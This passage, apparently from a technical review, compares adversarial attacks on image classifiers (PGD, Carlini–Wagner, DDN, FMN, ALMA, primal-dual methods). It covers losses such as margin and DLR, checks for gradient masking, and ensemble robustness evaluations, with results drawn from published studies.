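| 5 | 0.5625 | fails | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.594 | fails | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.609 | succeeds | 0.594 to 0.609 |
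| 8 | 0.602 | succeeds | 0.594 to 0.602 |

Unlike the L2 attack's search over c, this is literally a binary search over perturbation size.

The search over ε is sound only if PGD, once it can succeed at some budget, also succeeds at every larger one. An adversarial example within one budget is also within every larger budget, but PGD may fail to find it there. A larger ε moves the random start further from the image, and evaluators often increase the step size in proportion, so an iteration can jump over a small misclassified area. A larger region can also contain points where the loss is high but the predicted label is still correct, and PGD may end at one of them.

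Suppose PGD succeeds on an image for ε between 0.6 and 0.8, fails between 0.8 and 1.4, and succeeds again above that. The first round fails at ε = 1, so the search discards everything below 1. It ends at 1.406, more than twice the distance of the nearest adversarial example that PGD could have found. The result is still a valid upper bound, but the narrow final interval makes it look more precise than it is.

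Trying a coarse grid of budgets first would expose the problem. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack is probably flawed if its success falls as ε grows. Averages can hide such a drop, so the check should cover individual images.

### "CW" as the name of a loss

An attack combines a loss with an algorithm for optimising it, and either can be changed separately. Mądry and colleagues optimised Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with PGD. They label this attack "CW" in their tables, or "CW+" when the confidence κ is 50. It keeps the perturbation within a fixed L∞ budget and does not use the constant c or search for its value.

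| Network | L∞ budget | Attack | Iterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | 93.2% |
| | | PGD, margin loss ("CW") | 40 | 94.0% |
| | | PGD, margin loss, κ = 50 ("CW+") | 40 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD, cross-entropy | 20 | 45.8% |
| | | PGD, margin loss ("CW") | 30 | 46.8% |

All the runs on MNIST used a single start. Cross-entropy did slightly better on both networks, and on CIFAR-10 it did so with fewer iterations. These results compare only two losses on two adversarially trained networks, so they don't show how well the original Carlini–Wagner attack would have done.

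There is a good argument for the margin loss all the same, which is that cross-entropy can be high while the label is still correct. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, compare two perturbed versions of one image in a ten-class problem, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Highest probability of another class | 20.2% | 57.5% |
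| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Lead of the other class, in logits | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first version, which fails. That version lowers the correct class's probability but spreads the difference over several other classes, so none of them overtakes the correct class. The margin loss ranks the two versions correctly because it compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring other class.

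With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10 (2.30) guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability. A value below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees the correct label. Both versions above fall between these limits, where either outcome is possible.

This may explain a gap in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), whose models are about 60% accurate under PGD but only about 50% accurate under an attack labelled C&W. The paper attributes the gap to PGD pushing an image away from the correct class in any direction, while C&W looks for the easiest route to one particular class. If both attacks used the same norm and budget, true robust accuracy is at most about 50%, and the PGD figure is about ten points too high. If C&W was the L2 attack, the two percentages measure different things, so the gap needs no explanation.

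### Logit scale and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss that keeps the margin loss's comparison between classes but does not depend on the scale of the logits. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max{z_i : i ≠ y}) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. PGD maximises this loss, which lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once another class has the largest logit.

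The toy image has logits of 1.6, 2.4 and 1.0, and "bottom" is correct. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves the label alone but changes two of the three losses:

| Loss for PGD to maximise | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0 after rounding |
| Margin loss, without its cut-off | −0.8 | −80 |
| DLR | −0.57 | −0.57 |

As with defensive distillation, cross-entropy is affected most, because its gradient for the two bottom pixels also rounds to zero. The larger margin loss does little harm because PGD uses only the gradient's sign under L∞ and only its direction under L2, so a constant factor has no effect unless the numbers overflow or underflow.

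A factor that varies with the image causes more trouble. If a defence multiplies all logits by a positive number s(x), the labels stay the same. But while the correct class has the largest logit, an attack can raise the margin loss by moving to an image where s is smaller, without getting closer to the boundary. The DLR loss avoids this problem because s cancels.

The formula needs at least three classes. For a targeted attack on class t, Croce and Hein use z_y − z_t in the numerator and replace z_(3) with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without that replacement, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero and PGD could not make progress.

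They compared the losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, with 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Auto-PGD is their version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when too few updates raise the loss or the best loss stops improving, then continues from the best point so far.

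| Algorithm | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average by more than four points, while the better algorithm lowered it by one or two. Results varied widely between models, with the margin loss up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained for L2 robustness.

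These attacks became part of AutoAttack, an ensemble with fixed settings. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss against nine classes, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

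### What direct comparisons show

Carlini and Wagner made the earliest comparison in their own paper. They tested the L∞ version of their attack against the iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD without the random start. To get distances for the older method, they searched for the smallest successful ε, using a step size of 1/256. The table gives mean L∞ distances.

| Dataset | Target | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative gradient sign |
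|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| | Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| | Hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| | Random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99% success) |
| | Hardest | 0.01 | 0.03 (98% success) |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had its largest advantage over the older method on difficult targets, but took about ten times as long. The older method did better only for the easiest target on CIFAR-10. Steps finer than 1/256 might have widened that lead, because 1/256 is already half of the method's mean distance there. The two methods used different losses, so the table does not show how much of the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage comes from the margin loss.

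Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tested each attack in its usual norm and tuned both, trying up to 96 settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack. For reference they used their own attack, which starts from an image that is already misclassified and follows the decision boundary towards the original. These are the untargeted results:

| Model | PGD: accuracy at a fixed L∞ budget | Reference | Carlini–Wagner: median L2 distance | Reference |
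|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The two attacks do not always fail on the same networks. On the undefended ImageNet network, PGD missed by 14 points, while the Carlini–Wagner attack came within 8% of the reference. Both did badly on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the Carlini–Wagner distance was 2.8 times as large as necessary. Mądry and colleagues, who trained that network, had conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better solutions than PGD. They had restarted PGD 100,000 times on a few images and found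 very similar losses each time.

Brendel and colleagues chose each L∞ budget so that the best attack left the classifier with about 50% accuracy. Attacks tend to differ most at that accuracy, so PGD's shortfall would probably be smaller at other budgets.

Recent papers still run both attacks, but often in ways that prevent a comparison. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses Torchattacks for both, with 20 iterations each. PGD has an L∞ budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so its steps can add up to five times the budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack has c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, and the paper's definition of success rate sets no limit on the size of its perturbation. Over 20 iterations, it can change a mid-grey value by about 25 brightness levels, compared with 8 for PGD, but with c fixed, it fails on images that need a higher value, so the two success rates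 don't show which attack is better.

The printed formula can give a success rate above 100% because it divides the number of all images misclassified under attack by the number that the model originally classified correctly. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and the attack leaves all 100 misclassified, the rate is 125%. Counting only the misclassified images among those 80 would fix this.

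The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tests Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions during training. Adversarial training does best against PGD, but randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, is often competitive against the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack. The change of norm may partly explain this difference. Another likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein give this reason for not using FAB, which also returns images close to the boundary, against randomised defences. A higher κ would make the test fairer.

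One adversarially trained network in the benchmark keeps an accuracy of about 54.6% whether PGD runs for 10 or 50 iterations. This stability shows that PGD has converged, but a different attack could still find more adversarial examples, so the paper's figures are upper bounds on robustness. The paper instead takes such stability to mean that they are meaningful lower bounds.

### Choosing between them

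The choice between the two attacks depends first on the norm. Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators in 2019 to start with the Carlini–Wagner attack for L2 and with PGD for L∞. This division makes mathematical sense because, under L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack has to lower a limit on pixel changes in stages, while PGD simply clips each pixel. They recommended both attacks as starting points to adapt to the defence, and warned that no attack is strongest on every model.

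The number of gradients depends on what the evaluator wants to know. This table assumes 100 iterations per PGD run and the starting configuration of nine search steps of 1,000 iterations for the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Result wanted for one image | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure at one ε | 100 | 9,000 |
| Success or failure at 40 values of ε | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| A distance, with eight rounds of binary search | 800 | 9,000 |

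PGD needs fewer gradients in every row, even for a full curve, though five restarts would raise 4,000 gradients to 20,000. The reasons to use the Carlini–Wagner attack are therefore the quality of its L2 distances and the fact that it doesn't require choosing ε, a range of budgets or a step size tied to them. It also searches differently from PGD, so it may succeed on images where PGD fails. Running PGD alongside its predecessor adds much less, because those two attacks differ only in the random start.

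PGD is the practical choice for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' training procedure requires finding the highest loss within a fixed region for every image in every batch, which they approximated on CIFAR-10 with seven iterations. They used no restarts, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Replacing those seven gradients with 9,000 would increase the computation needed for training more than a thousandfold. Minimum-norm variants of PGD such as DDN are also fast enough to use in training.

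### When misleading gradients defeat both attacks

Both attacks follow gradients, so both can fail on a model whose gradients do not lead to its adversarial examples. Croce and Hein's results on four CIFAR-10 defences show how much these failures can vary. The numbers are robust accuracies, and FAB represents the minimum-norm family because AutoAttack does not include the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
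|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified softmax loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% |
| Level-set training | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% |

On the first two defences, changing the loss was enough to make PGD effective. The k-winners-take-all network is harder to attack because its output jumps as the input changes, so the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, and both versions of PGD did worse than random search. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced the network's accuracy to 8% on 500 images.

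Attacks without gradients have less information and should normally do worse, so a result like this one is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend several such checks:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It succeeds on images where PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack fails |
| Try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images | Random noise finds adversarial examples that the attack missed |
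| Transfer adversarial examples from a similar undefended model | They succeed where the direct attack fails |
| Compare many iterations with a single one | The single iteration does better |
| Allow very large perturbations | Accuracy stays above random guessing |

For the last check on PGD, the evaluator sets the L∞ budget to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no budget and should succeed on every image once c is high enough. Implausibly large distances are also a sign that it has failed. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9, so a larger median from the attack means it has missed closer examples.

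A model can pass all of these checks and still have adversarial examples that every attack in the evaluation misses. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore test the attack on a model they know is vulnerable. For each image, they replace the defended network's last layer with a new one, trained to separate random points well inside the ε-region from random points on its edge. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each of the edge points is an adversarial example for the original image. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this modified network. If the attack finds no adversarial examples, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

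The test can be too easy if adversarial examples fill much of the region. The researchers therefore also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries, and record how often these succeed. They rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since an attack that fails because of large logits should fail here too. The same test works for a minimum-norm attack if the evaluator counts only adversarial examples within distance ε as successes.

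Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, all for L∞, and 11 evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers broke the other two.

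## Have faster attacks replaced it?

For measuring L2 robustness, faster attacks have largely overtaken the Carlini–Wagner attack. On each of ten networks, an attack called ALMA found a smaller median perturbation in 1,000 iterations than the Carlini–Wagner attack did in up to 90,000. The newer attacks adjust either the size of the perturbation or the weight on the loss at every iteration, so they can correct a bad value at the next one. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the same weight, c, for a whole search step. It still has some uses, but the evidence for them is weaker than its popularity would lead you to expect.

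### DDN: changing the radius at every iteration

Rony and colleagues introduced Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) in 2018. DDN has no distance term and no constant c. It holds the perturbation at a chosen length, the radius, and changes that radius after every gradient. One iteration has three parts:

1. Check the label of the current image. If the image is adversarial, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
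2. Move the perturbation a set distance along the gradient of the cross-entropy.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to the new radius, then clip every pixel to its valid range.

In the linear example from the earlier sections, the boundary lies at a distance of 1.5. With the paper's settings, a starting radius of 1 and γ = 0.05, the first three iterations only increase the radius. The three iterations after the first success show how DDN closes in on the boundary:

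| Iteration | Is the current image adversarial? | New radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.050 |
| 2 | no | 1.103 |
| 3 | no | 1.158 |
| … | no | … |
| 9 | no | 1.551 |
| 10 | yes | 1.474 |
| 11 | no | 1.547 |
| 12 | yes | 1.470 |

A decrease followed by an increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful example is slightly closer to the original image than the last. After 35 iterations, the shortest successful perturbation has length 1.502. The search over c needed nine full runs of gradient descent on the same example. A deep network is harder because DDN must also find the right direction while the radius changes.

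γ limits how far the radius can move. A hundred decreases of 5% take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, equivalent to changing a single pixel by roughly one and a half brightness levels. A smaller γ would give finer steps, but the attack might not reach the closest adversarial examples in 100 iterations.

DDN also drops the margin loss. It uses only the direction of the cross-entropy gradient and adjusts the radius according to the predicted label. On a distilled network, that gradient can round to zero, which could leave an untargeted DDN run with no direction to follow.

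### FMN: estimating the distance to the boundary

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, returned to the difference between logits that Carlini and Wagner had used, without the cut-off, because it suffers less from saturation. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius with a linear estimate:

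ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q

L is the correct class's lead, and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The q-norm of the lead's gradient measures how fast a perturbation of a given size can reduce the lead. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. For the toy image, the lead is 0.8 and its gradient has the entries 2, 2, −2 and −2 (up to sign). The estimate is 0.8/4 = 0.2 under L2 and 0.8/8 = 0.1 under L∞. Both are the exact minimum distances because the toy classifier is linear. In a deep network, a flat region around the image makes the gradient small and the estimate far too large.

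After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows the radius much as DDN does, but γ falls towards 0.0001 over the run, so the oscillations fade. FMN also treats the radius as an upper limit, shortening only the perturbations that exceed it. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the exact radius, and Pintor and colleagues consider this rescaling harmful for sparse norms such as L0. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning the attack's settings, starts FMN with an infinite radius so that the search begins with no limit on the perturbation's size.

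### ALMA: learning the penalty weight during the run

ALMA, which Rony and colleagues published in 2020, is closer to Carlini and Wagner's design. It still minimises a distance plus a penalty for not being misclassified, but it updates the penalty's weight at every iteration. Its loss d is the rescaled logit difference described earlier, which is positive while the image is correctly classified and negative once it is not. The penalty P(d) has this slope:

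P′(d) = μ + 2μρd + ½ρ²d² for d ≥ 0

P′(d) = μ / (1 − ρd)² for d < 0

The multiplier μ is the slope at the boundary, and ρ controls how sharply the slope changes there. After each iteration, ALMA moves μ towards the current slope, by 10% of the difference in runs of 1,000 iterations.

For the toy image, d is 0.57. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.31 and μ rises to 1.13. If the perturbation instead produces logits of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.0, with "top" leading by 0.4, then d is −0.33, the slope is 0.56 and μ falls to 0.96. At the boundary, the slope equals μ, so μ stays the same.

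With a smooth penalty, such as the softplus loss in the linear example, the attack ends on the decision boundary only if the penalty weight has one exact value. ALMA searches for that value while it updates the image.

Standard augmented Lagrangian methods change μ only after gradient descent has nearly converged, which would require an outer loop again. Updating μ at every iteration avoids that loop but makes μ jump. The 90/10 averaging smooths the jumps, and on one MNIST image it reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and d has fallen by less than 5% over ten iterations.

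### The primal-dual attacks

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats the problem as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's norm and a loss. The other changes the weights, which always add up to 1, shifting weight towards the loss while the image is correctly classified and towards the norm once it is misclassified. Both players move at every iteration. The loss is log(1 + exp(m)), a smoothed version of the margin loss, where m is the correct class's lead. The attack keeps Adam as its optimiser.

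This basic version, PDGD, needs a norm with a useful gradient. PDPGD handles other norms by applying the gradient of the loss alone and then shrinking the perturbation with a rule specific to the norm. For L0, the rule sets every change with a magnitude below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the changes (0.3, 0.1, −0.25, 0.05) become (0.3, 0, −0.25, 0). A pixel that returns to its original value can change again later, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack never changes a pixel again once it has fixed it at its original value.

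All four newer attacks clip the pixels instead of using the tanh substitution. That fits Carlini and Wagner's test, in which clipping after each iteration worked about as well.

| Attack | Changes at every iteration | Loss | Distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | the image only | margin loss | yes |
| DDN | the image and the radius | cross-entropy | no |
| FMN | the image and the radius | margin loss without the cut-off | no |
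| ALMA | the image and the penalty weight | rescaled logit difference | yes |
| PDGD | the image and the penalty weight | smoothed margin loss | yes |

### Results against the Carlini–Wagner attack

The ALMA paper has the most useful comparison, because it tests most of these attacks on the same ten networks and runs the Carlini–Wagner attack for many iterations. The table shows median L2 distances for untargeted attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran nine search steps of 1,000 or 10,000 iterations each, and the other attacks each ran 1,000 iterations in total.

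| Network | C–W, 9×1,000 | C–W, 9×10,000 | DDN | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained for L2 | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, trained for L∞ | 3.32 | 2.28 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | failed | failed | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
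| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, trained for L2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

ALMA beat the longer Carlini–Wagner search on every network. The margin was a few per cent on most of the small-image networks, but on the undefended ImageNet network the Carlini–Wagner attack's median perturbation was twice as large as ALMA's. Even with only 100 iterations, ALMA's median was at most about 3% larger than that of the 9×10,000 Carlini–Wagner search, and often smaller, on the nine networks where the Carlini–Wagner attack worked.

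These results also add missing evidence on how many iterations the attack needs. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 per search step changed the median distance by at most 1% on seven of the nine networks. The change was larger on the two adversarially trained MNIST networks. On the one trained for L∞, the distance was 46% larger with 1,000 iterations than with 10,000. A limit of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable start, but evaluators still need to check whether it is enough for defended models. On ImageNet, ten times as many iterations gave no improvement, so short runs cannot explain the attack's poor results there.

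CROWN-IBP is a network trained to have provable L∞ robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 2.6% of its images, even with 90,000 iterations per image, while DDN succeeded on 99%. Pintor and colleagues saw the same failure on a network trained with a related method, even with starting values of c up to 1. They suggest that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images. Someone who used only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have wrongly reported very high L2 robustness.

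The Carlini–Wagner attack had a much smaller budget in the FMN experiments. Pintor and colleagues gave it nine search steps of up to 250 iterations, but they compared the attacks after 1,000 forward passes, when it could have finished only four steps. With settings tuned for each image, its median L2 distance on an undefended MNIST network was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for FMN, and both attacks reached 0.91 on one CIFAR-10 network. With one setting for all images, the gap was wider on a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues, where the median was 0.86 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.67 for FMN.

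The difference was largest on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where Carlini–Wagner's result was 4.22 and FMN's was 1.23. The short budget explains part of this, since the 9×10,000 search in the DDN paper reached a median of 2.11 on the Mądry team's MNIST network, though that is still far above FMN's result.

Matyasko and Chau compared their attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, run with nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each. Their attack used 500 iterations per start and another 500 to refine the best result, or 5,500 iterations with ten starts. On three CIFAR-10 networks, its mean L2 distances were about 4% smaller, and it took 19 minutes per 1,000 images, while Carlini–Wagner took more than four hours. On an MNIST network trained for L∞ robustness, its mean distance was 1.11, compared with 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner.

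On a reduced version of ImageNet, a single start of Matyasko and Chau's attack gave a perturbation size of 0.39 on the undefended network, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, limited to 1,000 iterations per search step, gave 0.75. Matyasko and Chau chose their own attack's learning rate from three values but fixed the Carlini–Wagner attack's at 0.01, which is probably too high for large photographs. Tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

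DDN's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack is mainly speed. When Matyasko and Chau gave DDN 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations on both adversarially trained networks, with a mean of 0.728 against DDN's 0.751 on one and 0.712 against 0.738 on the other.

### An ensemble without the Carlini–Wagner attack

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined the newer attacks into ensembles and tested them on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. The ensembles draw on seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero (for L0 only) and a new one, APGD_min.

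APGD_min turns Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the radius within a single run. It takes its first radius from a linear estimate like FMN's. When the current image is adversarial, the radius shrinks towards the best perturbation found so far, and otherwise it grows. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and continue from its best adversarial example.

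The researchers count every forward and every backward pass as one query, so an iteration uses two. They let each run use up to 1,000 queries and recorded how the distances fell during the run. A greedy algorithm then built an ensemble for each norm by repeatedly adding the extra queries that brought the largest gain per query. They measured the gain with AttackBench's optimality score, averaged over 17 of the models, and used the other 13 for testing.

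The L2 ensemble for 4,000 queries looks like this:

| Attack | Queries, first run | Queries, restarts |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | – |
| PDGD | 400 | 1,000 |
| APGD_min with the DLR loss | 400 | 700 |
| APGD_min with cross-entropy | 500 | – |

DDN and FMN receive no L2 queries, even in the 8,000- and 12,000-query ensembles. Given what the other attacks had already covered, the algorithm always gained more by using those queries elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that DDN and FMN are weak attacks.

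Scionis and colleagues compared the L2 ensemble with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. At 4,000 queries, the L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 test models. AutoAttack gives results at only one ε at a time, so they ran it at ten values and joined the points with straight lines, which could distort its score slightly. The result does not depend on that step, because at the customary ε alone, the models' robust accuracy under the L2 ensemble was equal to or lower than under AutoAttack in all 13 cases. For one ImageNet model, it was 16.8% under the L2 ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack.

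The ensembles did worse under L∞. Even with 12,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε on only five of the 13 models, though AutoAttack's average lead was just 0.2 percentage points. Under L1, with the same number of queries, they did so on ten models.

Scionis and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of the pool and gave no reason, so its absence doesn't show that they tested it and found it useless. The limit of 1,000 queries would have suited the attack badly, because that allows only 500 iterations in total, or about 55 for each of nine search steps. Because the attack was left out, the optimality scores can't identify images on which it would have found a closer adversarial example than the pool did.

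### Comparability with earlier results

Many published defences have a Carlini–Wagner result, so running the same attack on a new defence allows a direct comparison. Comparing results from different attacks can be badly misleading. On the MNIST network trained for L∞, the 9×10,000 Carlini–Wagner search gave a median distance of 2.28 and ALMA gave 1.55. A paper using Carlini–Wagner would have reported a distance 47% larger than a paper using ALMA on the same network.

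This argument works only if the settings match, and software defaults differ too widely to assume that they do. If the older model is available, running a stronger attack on both models gives a better comparison. Repeating the old attack is most useful when only the older model's published number is available.

### Diversity in an ensemble

An attack that is weaker on average can still improve an ensemble if it finds smaller perturbations for some images. The DDN paper has some evidence of this. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the mean L2 distance was 0.134 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.143 for DDN. Keeping the smallest perturbation that these two attacks and DeepFool found for each image reduced the mean to 0.128. DeepFool's own mean was 0.509, so it probably contributed little, and most of the improvement over the Carlini–Wagner attack alone must come from images for which DDN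 found a smaller perturbation.

It is less clear that the attack would add anything to a current ensemble. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. ALMA and PDGD minimise the same kind of weighted sum as the Carlini–Wagner attack, so they may already find most of what it would. The older attack also needs 18,000 queries for nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each, more than four times the query budget of the smallest ensemble. An evaluator could use those queries for restarts instead.

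An evaluator could test this by running the Carlini–Wagner attack after an ensemble of attacks, counting the images on which it lowers the smallest distance found, and comparing that number with the gain from giving the ensemble 18,000 more queries instead.

### Where it still finds smaller perturbations

Under L2, there is little evidence that the Carlini–Wagner attack still outperforms newer attacks. Matyasko and Chau measured robust accuracy at five distances on nine networks, and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in one of those 45 cases. It may still do best on some individual images, which these totals would not show.

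The better evidence comes from a different measure of size. LPIPS compares two images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, and it agrees with human judgements of similarity better than many older measures do. In the ALMA paper, Rony and colleagues replaced the L2 distance in the Carlini–Wagner objective with LPIPS and ran nine search steps of up to 1,000 iterations. The table gives median distances, multiplied by 100:

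| Network | Carlini–Wagner, 9×1,000 | ALMA, 100 | ALMA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | 0.50 | 6.76 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 0.64 | 7.66 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 2.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, trained for L2 | 2.22 | 3.96 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ | 1.68 | 2.99 | 2.11 |

The Carlini–Wagner objective gave smaller distances than ALMA's longer run on all four adversarially trained networks, but used about seven or eight times as many gradients. ALMA was still improving quickly between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so it might match those distances if given as many gradients. With CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, ALMA's longer run gave smaller distances on all six networks.
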